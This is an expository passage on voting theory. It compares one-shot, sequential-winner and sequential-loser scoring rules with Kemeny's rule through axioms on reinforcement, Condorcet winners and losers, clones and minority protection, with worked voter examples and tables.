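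The condition doesn't apply in the seven-voter example, because each branch returns a ranking that the other does not. If either branch returns only one ranking, that is the only ranking the two can share, so quasi-reinforcement and reinforcement coincide. A sequential rule can therefore fail reinforcement only when both branches have ties. Even then, it keeps every ranking the branches share, because a candidate with a top score in both branches also has a top score in the pool. The rule can fail only by returning additional rankings.

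Lederer calls the practical difference negligible. This is fair for large elections, where exact ties are rare, but less so for small committees. If five people rank ten applicants, at least five applicants get no first-place votes, so instant runoff starts with a tie among them.

Lederer notes that Merlin had observed before the dispute, in his 1996 manuscript *Scoring Runoff Rules are Consistent*, that sequential-loser rules satisfy quasi-reinforcement.

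### Agreeing on the winner but not on the ranking

Reinforcement for rankings applies only when the two branches produce the same full ranking. People who pool ballots usually care about a simpler condition, that a candidate who wins in both branches should win overall. Courtin, Mbih and colleagues (2010) prove in *The reinforcement axiom under sequential positional rules* that every elimination rule, including instant runoff and Coombs' rule, can violate this condition. They also estimate by simulation how often violations occur.

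No ties are necessary. Take two branches of 13 voters and count by instant runoff:

| Ballot | Branch 1 | Branch 2 | Pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| a>b>c | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| b>a>c | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| c>a>b | 3 | 6 | 9 |

Candidate a wins both branches, beating b by 7 to 6 in branch 1 after c drops out, and beating c by 7 to 6 in branch 2 after b drops out. When the two branches are pooled, a has 8 first places and b and c have 9 each, so a drops out first and finishes last. Then b beats c by 17 to 9.

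This does not contradict quasi-reinforcement, which sequential rules do satisfy. The axiom does not apply here because the branches return different rankings, a>b>c and a>c>b. This case is much more likely to trouble a returning officer than two sets of tied rankings that partly overlap.

Sequential-winner rules avoid this problem because their winner is the one-shot winner and the scores add. They can fail for last place instead. On the reversed ballots, sequential veto ranks candidate *a* last in both branches but first in the pool. One-shot rules avoid the problem for both first and last place, while Kemeny's rule can fail for either. Lederer's 2024 paper points out that Kemeny's rule satisfies reinforcement for rankings but not for winners.

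### Axioms that single out a family

A characterization is a theorem that the rules in a class, and no others, satisfy a list of axioms. Each family has a characterization that combines a condition on merging electorates with a condition on deleting candidates. The theorems also use basic conditions, including anonymity, neutrality and continuity. Continuity means that if one group's ballots are copied often enough, adding a second group can break ties in the first group's result but not otherwise change it. Most of the theorems also require a rule to return the common ranking when all voters agree, or at least when there is only one voter.

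| Family | Condition on merging | Condition on deleting |
|---|---|---|
| One-shot scoring | Reinforcement | Order never changes, with points from the full ballots |
| Sequential-winner | Reinforcement at the top | Independence at the top |
| Sequential-loser | Reinforcement at the bottom | Independence at the bottom |
| Kemeny | Reinforcement | Independence at the top and at the bottom |

The oldest results, from John Smith in 1973 and H. Peyton Young in 1975, show that an anonymous and neutral rule for choosing winners is a scoring rule if and only if it is continuous and satisfies reinforcement for winners. The table's version for rankings comes from Lederer's 2024 paper and is close to Smith's theorem on rankings.

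Smith wrote that it would be "interesting, but perhaps very difficult" to characterize elimination by scores in the same way. Freeman and colleagues did so four decades later with a short argument. Reinforcement at the bottom applies the winner condition to last place. If some candidates can finish last in both branches, exactly those candidates can finish last in the pool. If a rule also satisfies independence at the bottom, the last-placed candidate can be deleted and the rest ranked by the same rule, so the whole ranking depends only on who can finish last in each set of candidates. Choosing who finishes last is a rule for choosing one candidate, and it satisfies the axioms of Smith and Young, so it must work by points. Hence the original rule eliminates by points. The reversed theorem for sequential-winner rules relies on reinforcement at the top, so the 2023 paper's mistake about full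 reinforcement does not affect it.

Lederer finds reinforcement at the bottom unconvincing, writing in the 2026 paper that "we struggle to see why this condition would be desirable". One argument for it is that if two committees both put the same proposal last, a merged result that puts it first is hard to defend, and sequential veto produces such a result on the reversed ballots above. Another is that Smith and Young imposed the same condition on winners, and few people find that strange. But the condition is a weak reason for electing somebody by instant runoff, because voters in an ordinary election hardly care about agreement on last place, and instant runoff can put a candidate who won in both branches last when they are merged.

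A merging condition on whole rankings would be more satisfying. Boehmer and colleagues left open whether such a condition could characterize sequential-loser rules. Lederer doubts it, because many other rules satisfy all the same conditions. For example, each scoring vector defines a rule that gives every ranking a total by adding the first candidate's score on the full ballots, the second candidate's score once the first is removed, and so on. The rule then chooses the ranking with the highest total. A sequential-winner rule instead picks the candidate with the highest score in each round, without considering later rounds.

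With Borda points, this sum counts the pairs on which voters agree with the ranking, so the rule that maximizes it is Kemeny's. Sequential Borda is a greedy version of that rule. It picks the candidate with the most points at each step, which can miss the largest sum. In the earlier example, 3 voters have a>b>c and 2 have b>c>a. Sequential Borda ranks b first with 7 points and then a with 3, for a sum of 10. The Kemeny ranking, a>b>c, starts with only 6 points for a but then gets 5 for b, for a sum of 11.

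With plurality points, the same change repairs the seven-voter counterexample. In the second branch, a>c>b sums to 2+3 = 5 and b>a>c to 2+4 = 6, so only b>a>c survives. In the pool, it beats a>b>c by 9 to 7. All the rules that maximize the sum satisfy full reinforcement and independence at the top, so these two conditions do not distinguish among them. Quasi-reinforcement is weaker than full reinforcement and does not separate them from the sequential-winner rules. Extra conditions on majorities, clones or minorities are needed, and these tend to single out one rule rather than a family.

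### How one-shot scoring and Kemeny's rule are related

Young characterized Kemeny's rule in 1988. Lederer's 2024 paper proves a variant of Young's theorem and the theorem for one-shot scoring, both of which follow from a single result about a larger class, the bivariate scoring rules. Under such a rule, a voter who ranks x in place i and y in a lower place j gives every output ranking that puts x above y a number of points that may depend on i and j. The rule returns the rankings with the most points.

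If every pair is worth one point, the result is Kemeny's rule. If a pair is worth the difference between the scores for the two places, the result is the one-shot rule for those scores. For Borda, that difference is the number of places between the two candidates. In the five-voter example, three voters put a directly above b, which gives 3 points to a>b. The other two voters rank b>c>a, with b two places above a, which gives 4 points to b>a. So Borda puts b above a although the majority prefers a.

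This also explains why Borda's rule and Kemeny's rule behave differently when a candidate is deleted. Deleting a candidate whom a voter ranks between a and b shrinks that voter's distance between them, which can change how Borda's rule ranks a and b. Kemeny's rule uses only the order in which voters rank the candidates, and deletion doesn't change the order of those that remain.

### Rankings as estimates of a true order

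Reinforcement also bears on the statistical reading of voting, in which each ballot is an independent, noisy report of a true order. A noise model gives the probability of each ballot for each possible true order, and the maximum likelihood estimate is the order under which the observed ballots are most probable. Since the ballots are independent, their probabilities multiply and the logarithms add:

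log P(all ballots | order) = sum over the ballots of log P(ballot | order)

Pooling two electorates therefore adds their totals. If an order is best for both electorates, it is also best for the pool, and any order that is worse than it for either electorate is worse for the pool. This property is called reinforcement, and a rule that fails it cannot be the maximum likelihood estimate for any noise model of this kind.

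Like Kemeny's rule, whose noise model was described earlier, every one-shot scoring rule has a noise model. For three candidates, let the log-probability of a ballot be twice the points it gives to the truly best candidate plus the points it gives to the second best, up to a constant. The total over all ballots is then twice the first-ranked candidate's score plus the second-ranked candidate's score, up to a constant, and it is highest when the candidates are ranked by score. The 2023 paper said that all sequential rules satisfy reinforcement, but some do not, and for those rules the failure is an obstacle to an exact noise model.

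Since only ties break reinforcement, instant runoff might still be a maximum likelihood estimate if tied elections are ignored. *Preference Functions That Score Rankings and Maximum Likelihood Estimation* (Conitzer, Rognlie and Xia, 2009) examines this possibility. It proves that a neutral rule is a maximum likelihood estimate exactly when each ballot gives points to each possible output ranking and the rule returns the rankings with the highest total. Instant runoff isn't of this form, but it belongs to a wider class of rules that use several such point systems in a fixed order, each one only breaking ties left by those before it.

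The strict order is the obstacle, even in elections without ties. Under instant runoff, a candidate who is one first-place vote short in the opening round is eliminated, however lopsided the later contests would have been. A sum of log-probabilities gives the evidence from each round a fixed weight, so with enough voters a large margin in a later round outweighs a single vote in the first. A noise model can still reproduce every untied instant runoff result up to some fixed number of voters, but the model has to be contrived. For 1,000 voters, a single first-place vote for the worst candidate has to weigh more than a thousand first-place votes in the next round, which few people would accept as a description of how voters make mistakes.

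The same idea suggests a way to break ties. For sequential plurality, the tie-break compares all the tied rankings by the first-place count in the second round, then by the count in the third, and so on. In the second branch of the seven-voter example, a>b>c has 3 first places in its second round and b>a>c has 4, so only b>a>c remains. It also beats a>b>c in the pool, by 6 to 4, so reinforcement no longer fails there. But the tie-break violates continuity. If one voter with a>b>c joins any number of copies of that second branch, a has one more first place than b and so comes first, although the copies alone return only b>a>c. Returning all tied rankings keeps continuity but gives up the full reinforcement that the tie-break provides.

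## What the theorems say about following a majority

Kemeny's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, and it always returns any full ranking that more than half of the voters submit. Among the nine scoring rules, only Baldwin's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first, and only Coombs' rule and sequential plurality always return a majority's ranking.

### Borda scores as sums of margins

The margin of x over y is the number of voters who prefer x to y minus the number who prefer y to x. Adding up a candidate's margins over all its rivals gives a centred version of its Borda score:

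β(x) = sum of margin(x, y) over all rivals y

With n voters, m candidates and 0 points for last place, β(x) equals twice the Borda score of x minus n(m−1). So β ranks the candidates in the same order as the Borda score, and β(x) is positive exactly when x scores above the average. The centred scores β(x) add up to zero, because the margin of y over x is minus the margin of x over y.

A Condorcet winner has a positive margin over every rival, so its centred score is positive. The centred scores add up to zero, so some other candidate's score is negative, and the Condorcet winner is never the lowest scorer. Baldwin's rule removes the lowest scorer in each round. Removing a candidate doesn't change how voters order the rest, so the Condorcet winner still beats every remaining rival and survives the next round for the same reason. It is therefore the last candidate left, however the rule breaks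 ties.

One-shot Borda has no such guarantee. In the earlier five-voter profile (3 voters a>b>c, 2 voters b>c>a), it ranked b above the Condorcet winner a, while Baldwin's rule ranked a first. Removing c subtracts each remaining candidate's margin over c from its centred score. This lowers a's score from 2 to 1 and b's from 4 to −1.

In *Borda count in n dimensional issue space*, Feld and Grofman use the same profile to show that the Borda winner can differ from the Condorcet winner even when preferences are single-peaked. Preferences are single-peaked here because, with a, b and c placed on a line from left to right, each voter likes candidates less the further they are in either direction from that voter's favourite. This guarantees that a Condorcet winner exists, namely the median voter's favourite.

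One-shot Borda can do worse than second place:

- 2 voters: a>b>c>d
- 2 voters: a>c>b>d
- 2 voters: b>c>d>a
- 1 voter: c>b>d>a

Four of the seven voters rank a first, so a beats every other candidate by 4 to 3. The Borda scores are 12 for a, 14 for b, 13 for c and 3 for d, so a finishes third. It can't finish last, because a Condorcet winner's Borda score is always above average.

### Why elimination needs Borda scores

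Smith (1973), in *Aggregation of Preferences with Variable Electorate*, showed that Borda is the only scoring vector for which elimination always elects the Condorcet winner. Doi and Nakamura (2026), in *Condorcet-loser dominance among scoring rules*, state that Borda is the only scoring rule under which a Condorcet winner never finishes last. The two results are equivalent because an elimination rule removes whoever finishes last.

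With three candidates, it is easy to construct failures for vectors other than Borda. Let first place be worth 1, second place t and last place 0, so Borda is t = 1/2. For t < 1/2, suppose k voters rank a>c>b, k rank b>c>a and one ranks c>a>b. Candidate c beats each rival by one vote. But c scores 2kt+1, while a scores k+t and b scores k, so c comes last when k > 1/(1−2t). With plurality (t = 0), k = 2 is enough, which means five voters. With t = 0.49, the smallest k is 51, which means 103 voters.

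If t is larger than 1/2, take k voters for each of c>a>b, c>b>a, a>b>c and b>a>c, and add one more with c>a>b. Then c has the lowest score when k exceeds 1/(2t−1). For veto, k = 2 is enough, which gives nine voters. Five of them rank c first, but the other four rank it last, which is more last places than a or b gets. Coombs' rule therefore begins by removing c, although a majority ranks it first.

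A similar construction works for any number of candidates. If the points aren't evenly spaced, we can spread x over the places so that its average place is the middle one but its average points are below the mean of the vector. We then have the other candidates fill the remaining places in every possible order equally often, so x ties with each rival head to head but has the lowest score. If we copy these ballots enough times and add one ballot with x on top, x becomes a Condorcet winner but stays in last place.

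Smith's result and the five-voter profile together also show that no one-shot or sequential-winner rule always puts the Condorcet winner first, whatever its vector. Both kinds of rule put the top scorer of the original profile first. If the top scorer were always the Condorcet winner when one exists, a Condorcet winner would never finish last, so by Smith's result the vector would have to be Borda. But in the five-voter profile, the top Borda scorer is not the Condorcet winner.

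Freeman and colleagues characterized a class of elimination rules by a set of axioms. Adding the Condorcet condition to those axioms leaves only Baldwin's rule. Nanson's method also always elects a Condorcet winner when there is one, but it falls outside their class because it can remove several candidates at once.

### Condorcet losers

Sequential Borda always puts a Condorcet loser last. This follows from the reversal identity, because Baldwin's rule always puts a Condorcet winner first. It can also be proved directly. A Condorcet loser scores below average in every round and the highest scorer never does, so the rule never picks the Condorcet loser while anyone else remains. Boehmer and colleagues point out that this property distinguishes sequential Borda from the other rules in its family.

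Baldwin's rule doesn't give this guarantee. Reversing the five-voter profile gives 3 voters who rank c>b>a and 2 who rank a>c>b. Candidate a loses to both rivals by 3 to 2. The centred scores are −2 for a, −4 for b and 6 for c. Baldwin's rule removes b first and returns c>a>b, as one-shot Borda does. Sequential Borda ranks c first, and b then beats a, so it returns c>b>a.

The other elimination rules never put a Condorcet loser first, because their last round is a majority vote between two candidates, which a Condorcet loser would lose. For the same reason, no sequential-winner rule puts a Condorcet winner last. But in the 12-voter profile, instant runoff ranked the Condorcet winner, c, last, and sequential plurality ranked the Condorcet loser, a, first.

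Borda attacked plurality with an example of this kind. Of 21 voters, 8 rank a>b>c, 7 rank b>c>a and 6 rank c>b>a. Plurality elects a, although the other 13 voters prefer both b and c to a. Under Borda's own method, a gets 16 points, b gets 28 and c gets 19.

Peter Fishburn and William Gehrlein showed in 1976 that Borda is the only scoring vector that never gives a Condorcet loser the top score, which is Smith's result with the ballots reversed. Doi and Nakamura cite calculations by Lepelley, Pierron and Valognes of how often other vectors elect a Condorcet loser when there is one, for three candidates and 101 voters. The probability is 4.7% for plurality, 4.5% for veto, and 0.1% for a vector with t = 0.4.

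Doi and Nakamura prove that a vector close to Borda is safer than a distant one only on average. For any two different vectors other than Borda, each elects a Condorcet loser on some profile where the other doesn't. So even t = 0.499 elects a Condorcet loser on some profiles where plurality doesn't. The same is true of sequential-winner rules, since they rank the one-shot winner first.

### Baldwin, Nanson and a rule in between

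The proof for Baldwin's rule uses only the fact that a Condorcet winner scores above average. A rule could therefore remove more candidates per round, as long as it keeps everyone above the average. Nanson's method does this, and in *Cases of More than Three Candidates* he noted that it can't reject a candidate whom a majority considers better than each of the others. According to Baldwin's *The Technique of the Nanson Preferential Majority System of Election* (1926), a 1925 conference on university elections thought Nanson's method the best of the majority methods but worried about the work of counting. A table of margins removes most of that work, because each later round only requires subtracting entries from the previous scores, without going back to the ballots.

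*Recursive Borda Aggregation* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) treats these methods as one class. In each round, a rule in this class uses only the current Borda scores to decide whom to remove, and it removes at least everyone with the lowest score. It stops when all remaining scores are equal. Candidates removed together share a place, so the output can contain ties. In this class, Baldwin's rule removes all the lowest scorers at once, whereas the version used so far removes one of them and lists the results of every tie-break.

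A single voter with the ballot a>b>c>d>e is enough to distinguish three notable members of the class. The candidates' scores are 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the average is 2.

| Rule | Whom it cuts | First cut | Final ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baldwin | Lowest score | e | a>b>c>d>e |
| Strict Nanson | Below average | d, e | a>b>c, then d and e level |
| Nanson | Average or below | c, d, e | a>b, then c, d and e level |

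Nanson's method therefore fails to reproduce the only voter's ranking. This matters little for choosing one winner, but it is a weakness for a committee that needs a complete ranking.

Goto and Nakada prove that a rule in this class always puts a Condorcet winner alone in first place if and only if it never cuts an above-average candidate. The "if" part is the proof given above. For the other part, go back to the five voters with 3 ballots a>b>c and 2 ballots b>c>a, where the Borda scores are 6, 7 and 2. A rule that cut b there would do no harm, because a is the Condorcet winner. But another profile has the same scores:

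- 2 voters: b>a>c
- 2 voters: a>b>c
- 1 voter: c>b>a

Here b beats a by 3 to 2 and c by 4 to 1. A rule that looks only at scores must also cut b here, and so removes a Condorcet winner. For every above-average candidate, there is a profile with the same scores, possibly all multiplied by the same number, in which that candidate is a Condorcet winner. Nanson's rule therefore makes the largest cuts that still protect a Condorcet winner, while Baldwin's makes the smallest cuts that the class allows. Many hybrids lie between them, such as a rule that follows Baldwin when the number of candidates is odd and strict Nanson when it is even.

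### Axioms that separate the three

The characterization by Freeman and colleagues lists the Condorcet condition among its axioms, so it can't persuade anyone who doubts that condition. Goto and Nakada derive the condition from other requirements. All three of their characterizations use neutrality and independence at the bottom, and require that a lone voter's favourite survive the first round. They also require that when two branches of an electorate are merged, the pooled electorate cuts any candidate that both branches cut in the first round. If both branches cut exactly the same candidates, so does the pooled electorate, and a branch that ranks all candidates equally has no effect on which ones are cut.

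The rest of the axioms concern who else goes out:

- **Baldwin:** if any candidates go out first in both branches, the pool cuts only those (reinforcement at the bottom). The rule must also satisfy *cancellation*, meaning that all candidates share one place if every head-to-head contest is a tie.
- **Strict Nanson:** a candidate who survives the first round in both branches survives it in the pool, unless the pool ranks everybody level. A candidate who ties with every rival also survives, with the same exception.
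- **Nanson:** a candidate who ties with every rival always goes out.

A six-voter example shows that Nanson's method fails Baldwin's merging condition. In one branch, three voters rank a>c>b, and Nanson's method cuts b and c. In the other, two voters rank a>b>c and one ranks b>c>a, and the method cuts only c. When the branches are pooled, the centred scores are 8 for a and −4 each for b and c, so the method cuts both b and c, even though c is the only candidate cut in both branches.

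The Condorcet condition follows in three steps.

1. Take a cyclic electorate with one voter each for a>b>c, b>c>a and c>a>b. Neutrality treats a, b and c alike. Swapping two names reverses the cycle, so the cycle and its reverse must cut the same candidates. Merging the two makes every contest a tie, and cancellation then puts everyone level. If the two cycles had agreed on cutting only some of the candidates, the pool would have had to cut the same ones. So a cycle has to rank everyone level.
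2. By the merging condition, adding cycles to an electorate doesn't change the first cut. Without its cycles, a table of margins contains exactly the information in the Borda scores. The first cut therefore depends only on those scores.
3. Suppose a rule cuts an above-average candidate x. Relabel the other candidates in every possible way and merge the resulting electorates. Each of them cuts x, so the pool does as well, although x now scores above all the others, who are level. Goto and Nakada show that a rule that does this must also cut a lone voter's favourite in some election, which the axioms forbid.

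So nobody above average ever goes out, and a Condorcet winner is always above average.

The derivation is informative, but it relies on cancellation, which already rules out plurality scores. Suppose 2 voters rank a>b>c, 2 rank c>b>a, 1 ranks b>a>c and 1 ranks c>a>b. The ballots form pairs of exact opposites, so every pairwise contest ends 3–3, and cancellation requires a three-way tie. But c has three first places, a has two and b has one, so instant runoff removes b. Someone who thinks first places deserve extra weight will object to cancellation for the same reason that they object to the Condorcet condition.

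*Note on an Axiomatization of the Baldwin Rule* (Goto and Nakada, 2026) gives a simpler proof for Baldwin's rule, using relabelled and copied ballots instead of the algebra of cycles, but it starts from stronger assumptions. The rule must reproduce a lone voter's whole ranking, and cancellation applies whenever all Borda scores are equal, even if the head-to-head contests are not ties. These assumptions partly build in the special role of Borda scores, which the longer proof has to derive.

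The three rules also differ when a candidate narrowly misses being a Condorcet winner. Suppose x loses to nobody and beats at least one rival. Baldwin and strict Nanson always place x at the top, possibly tied with others. Nanson's rule may first remove the rivals that x beats, which leaves x with only ties and an exactly average score, so it then removes x too. Now suppose x beats nobody and loses to at least one rival. Both Nanson rules remove x in the first round, while Baldwin's rule may keep x because another candidate scores even lower. Only strict Nanson guarantees both results, but it produces more ties than Baldwin's rule.

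### Copying the ranking of a majority

Kemeny's rule copies a ranking that more than half of the voters submit, because that ranking agrees with every head-to-head majority.

Coombs' rule also returns the majority's ranking when more than half of the voters share the same one. The majority's last choice has more than half of the last places, so the rule removes it. The same voters still agree on who comes last among the remaining candidates, so the argument repeats. Sequential plurality works the same way from the top, since the majority's favourite among the remaining candidates has more than half of the first places in every round.

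Freeman and colleagues prove that Coombs' rule is the only elimination rule that always returns the ranking shared by a majority with identical ballots. Their proof relies on a 1992 result by Dominique Lepelley that plurality is the only scoring rule that always elects a candidate with more than half of the first places. With the ballots reversed, this means that veto is the only scoring rule that always gives last place to a candidate with more than half of the last places. Any other scoring rule therefore has a profile where a majority ranks some candidate a last, but some candidate b scores lower than a. If the voters in this majority all switch to the same ballot, with a last, b in whichever other place earns the fewest points, and the remaining candidates in any fixed order, then a's score stays the same and b's doesn't rise. Since b still scores lower than a, the elimination rule doesn't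 remove a first, and so doesn't rank a last as the majority does. Boehmer and colleagues obtain the corresponding theorem for sequential plurality by reversal.

Five voters and four candidates are enough to make all seven other rules fail. Three voters rank a>b>c>d, and two rank b>d>a>c.

| Scores | One-shot | Removing winners | Removing losers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plurality | a>b>c>d and a>b>d>c | a>b>c>d | a>b>c>d and a>b>d>c |
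| Veto | a>b>c>d and b>a>c>d | a>b>c>d and b>a>c>d | a>b>c>d |
| Borda | b>a>d>c | b>a>c>d | a>b>d>c |

The Borda scores of a, b, c and d are 11, 12, 3 and 4. Each of the three majority voters gives a one point more than b, but each of the other two gives b two points more than a, so b finishes one point ahead. The same arithmetic puts d ahead of c. One-shot Borda therefore gets both pairs wrong. Sequential Borda orders c and d correctly because it compares them after removing a and b. Baldwin's rule orders a and b correctly because it compares them after removing c and d.

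In the table, the plurality and veto rules fail only because of ties, but they can also fail without ties. With 3 voters for a>b>c and 2 for c>b>a, instant runoff first removes b, which has no first places, and returns a>c>b instead of the majority's a>b>c. Reversing these ballots gives an example for sequential veto.

The requirement to copy a majority's ranking is modest, because it applies only when more than half the voters submit the same ranking. That could easily happen on a panel of five ranking three or four applicants, but it will almost never happen with thousands of voters and ten candidates. The requirement also does not protect a majority whose members agree on their favourite but disagree about the rest. In the nine-voter example, Coombs' rule removed such a favourite in the first round, whereas sequential plurality would have put that candidate first.

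### The nine rules and Kemeny's

The table covers all profiles with any number of candidates, so "no" means that the rule fails on at least one profile.

| Rule | Condorcet winner always first | Condorcet winner never last | Condorcet loser always last | Condorcet loser never first | Copies a majority ranking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-shot plurality | No | No | No | No | No |
| One-shot veto | No | No | No | No | No |
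| One-shot Borda | No | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Sequential plurality | No | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Sequential veto | No | Yes | No | No | No |
| Sequential Borda | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Instant runoff | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Coombs' rule | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Baldwin's rule | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Kemeny's rule | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

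## What the theorems say about clones, minorities and stable top places

Instant runoff fails most of the majority conditions, but it does better when similar candidates compete or a large minority backs one candidate, and theorems single it out for both. Sequential plurality's strength is that its top places don't depend on how voters order the candidates further down.

### Adding a copy of a candidate

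Candidates are clones if every ballot ranks them, in any order, with no other candidate in between. Freeman and colleagues give the example of a robot that must either put on rain boots and wade through a stream or walk to a bridge. If somebody lists "left boot first" and "right boot first" as two plans, every evaluator will rank them side by side, and the choice between stream and bridge shouldn't depend on the extra entry.

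Suppose that 7 of 12 voters prefer a to b. Then a wins under any of the nine rules. Now a clone a′ enters:

- 4 voters: a>a′>b
- 3 voters: a′>a>b
- 5 voters: b>a>a′

The clones a and a′ split the seven first places 4 to 3, so b leads with 5. One-shot plurality and sequential plurality both start from this count and return b>a>a′. Instant runoff removes a′ and transfers its three ballots to a, which then leads b by 7 to 5, as before, so it returns a>b>a′.

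Under other rules, a clone can help the original candidate. Suppose instead that the loser b gets a clone b′, which every voter ranks directly below b, giving 7 ballots a>b>b′ and 5 ballots b>b′>a. The Borda scores are 17 for b, 14 for a and 5 for b′. One-shot Borda now puts b first, although seven of the twelve voters still prefer a. Veto also puts b first, because no voter now ranks b last.

Baldwin's rule removes b′ and puts a first here, but adding clones can change its winner too. Freeman and colleagues take 2 voters with a>b>c, 1 with b>c>a and 1 with c>a>b, and Baldwin's rule returns only a>b>c. They then split a into two clones, a and a′. The first two voters rank the clones in opposite orders, and the other two rank a above a′. Now b and c tie for the lowest score, and if the rule removes b, c can finish first.

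When the majorities form a cycle, adding a clone can change the winner under Kemeny's rule. Take 4 voters with a>b>c, 5 with b>c>a and 6 with c>a>b. Candidate a beats b by 10 to 5, b beats c by 9 to 6, and c beats a by 11 to 4. Kemeny's rule overrides the narrowest majority, b's win over c, and returns c>a>b. Now suppose every voter ranks a clone c′ directly below c. Keeping c and c′ above b overrides two majorities with a margin of 3 each, for a total of 6. Ranking b first overrides only a's majority over b, which has a margin of 5. The Kemeny ranking becomes b>c>c′>a, and c drops from first place to second.

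### Which clone stands for the group

Clones need not finish next to each other. In the example above, instant runoff ranked the clones a and a′ on either side of b, as a>b>a′, so a clone axiom for rankings has to say which clone replaces the original candidate. Freeman and colleagues choose the highest, which Boehmer and colleagues call top replacement. Keeping only the highest clone gives a>b, the same ranking instant runoff gives without the clone. Keeping only the lowest would give b>a, so instant runoff fails the version with bottom replacement.

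For sequential veto it is the other way round. Suppose that 7 of 12 voters prefer b to a, and a gets a clone:

- 4 voters: b>a>a′
- 3 voters: b>a′>a
- 5 voters: a>a′>b

The clones split the majority's last places, so a has 3, a′ has 4 and b has 5. Sequential veto puts a first, then ranks b above a′ by 7 to 5, and returns a>b>a′. The lowest clone finishes below b, as a did alone, so bottom replacement holds. But a has reached first place by running with a copy of itself, even though most voters reject it, so top replacement is the version that matters for electing somebody. Bottom replacement suits a committee that must cut the lowest-ranked project, since a department that submits a weak project as two can't save both.

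Boehmer and colleagues list instant runoff as the only rule, among the nine and Kemeny's, that satisfies top replacement. Splitting a candidate into clones divides its first places among them and leaves the other candidates' counts unchanged, so the first candidate eliminated is either a clone or the one that would have been eliminated anyway. If a clone is eliminated, its ballots pass to another clone, because clones are next to each other on every ballot. The last surviving clone has all the first places that the original would have had, and the count continues as if there had been no clones.

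### Why other scores fail the clone test

Freeman and colleagues prove that instant runoff is the only elimination rule based on scores that is independent of clones and can reproduce a unanimous ranking. Their proof narrows down the scoring vector.

1. All the places between first and last must be worth the same. Take the two ballots a>c>b>d and b>d>a>c. Candidates c and d are each second once and last once, so they tie under every vector. After a is split, the ballots are a>a′>c>b>d and b>d>a>a′>c, where c is third and fifth while d is second and fifth. If second and third place are worth different amounts, the tie is gone. Now add ballots that treat c and d alike but leave both far behind everybody else. After the split only one of them can go out first, whereas before it either both could or neither could. Similar examples deal with the other middle places.
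2. This leaves vectors of the form (x, 0, …, 0, y), and further examples show that neither x nor y can be negative. Veto drops out here, because it has y = −1.
3. Apart from plurality, every vector still standing gives points for a last place. With a single voter, such a rule never eliminates that voter's last choice first, so it can't return the voter's own ranking.

The theorem covers only rules that choose each loser by points. Freeman and colleagues also describe *nested runoff voting*, which in every round runs instant runoff on the reversed ballots and eliminates the winner of that count. It is independent of clones too, but it fails reinforcement at the bottom, the axiom that Lederer finds hard to justify. Freeman and colleagues left open whether some other elimination rule is independent of clones when only the winner is considered.

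Exact clones are rare in large electorates, where some voter will almost always rank a third candidate between two similar ones. The axiom is more relevant to plans, products or online identities, which are easy to duplicate.

### A first-place share that keeps a candidate off the bottom

Lederer characterizes instant runoff using *minority protection* instead of reinforcement at the bottom. Minority protection requires that, with m candidates, a candidate whom more than 1/m of the voters put first never finishes last. Instant runoff satisfies this because 1/m is the average share of first places, so a candidate with a larger share can't have the fewest. The candidate's share also never falls as others drop out.

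In an earlier example, 3 voters ranked a>b>c and 2 ranked c>b>a, and instant runoff returned a>c>b instead of the majority's ranking. Two fifths of the voters put c first, which is more than a third, so c must not finish last. One-shot plurality also returns a>c>b. The other seven rules and Kemeny's all put c last.

Copying the majority's ranking a>b>c violates minority protection here, because it puts c last. With three or more candidates, no rule can satisfy both requirements, so the choice between them depends on what the ranking is for. If the five voters are judges estimating quality, three of them think c is the worst, and there is little reason to place it above b, which nobody ranked last. If they are members of a club choosing which activities to fund, a group of two out of five has some claim to keep its favourite out of last place.

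Lederer proved that instant runoff is the only rule that satisfies anonymity, neutrality, continuity, independence at the bottom, minority protection and quasi-reinforcement. Quasi-reinforcement is a condition on merging two electorates when every output for one is also an output for the other.

1. Describe a profile by a list of numbers, one for each possible ballot, that counts how many voters cast it. Quasi-reinforcement implies that the profiles for which the rule returns a given ranking form a convex cone, up to its boundary. Merging or copying such profiles never leads out of it.
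2. A flat boundary separates the cones of any two rankings. Such a boundary amounts to a weight for each ballot, and the sign of the weighted total tells on which side a profile lies.
3. With two candidates, minority protection and continuity already give majority rule. For more candidates, assume that the rule is instant runoff whenever there are fewer. Lederer constructs profiles for which the rule must return two particular rankings at once, so these profiles lie on the boundary between them.
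4. Those profiles determine the weights. Suppose one ranking ends in x and the other in y. A ballot that puts x first counts −1 for the ranking ending in x, a ballot that puts y first counts +1, and all others count 0. The rule can therefore return a ranking only if its last candidate has the fewest first places.
5. Independence at the bottom allows that candidate to be deleted, and the assumption about fewer candidates settles the rest.

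Most of the axioms are needed. Kemeny's rule satisfies all of them except minority protection, and one-shot plurality satisfies all except independence at the bottom. Anonymity follows from the other axioms, and Lederer leaves open whether neutrality does.

Minority protection concerns only first places, so it is not very surprising that it leads to plurality scores. The theorem is still informative, because the axiom does not determine how to choose among candidates below the 1/m mark, or who comes first. The merging and deletion conditions determine both.

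### Shares of the places for larger groups

Minority protection is a weak form of proportional representation. The usual condition for elections with several seats is proportionality for solid coalitions, which goes back to the philosopher Michael Dummett's 1984 book *Voting Procedures*. Voters form a solid coalition for a set of candidates if each of them ranks everyone in the set above everyone outside it. *Candidate Monotonicity and Proportionality for Lotteries and Non-Resolute Rules* (2024) also starts from solid coalitions. With k seats, Dummett's condition requires that a coalition of ℓ/k of the voters get at least ℓ of its candidates elected, if it supports that many. For a ranking, one can require this of the first k places for every k.

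Lederer shows that under instant runoff, if more than 1/k of the voters rank every candidate in a set above all others, at least one of the set finishes among the top k−1. As long as any of the set remain, these voters' ballots count for them. When only one is left, it has more than 1/k of the votes. That is above average while k or more candidates remain, so it cannot be eliminated. With k = 2, this means that if a majority prefers a set of candidates to all others, one of the set finishes first.

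It doesn't guarantee a second place, as nine voters show:

- 6 voters: a>b>c>d
- 2 voters: c>d>b>a
- 1 voter: d>c>b>a

Two thirds of the voters rank a and b above c and d, so a and b should get two of the top three places. But all six of these voters put a first, so b has no first places and instant runoff returns a>c>d>b. Candidate a has far more votes than it needs, and instant runoff, unlike multi-seat STV, has no way to transfer the surplus to b.

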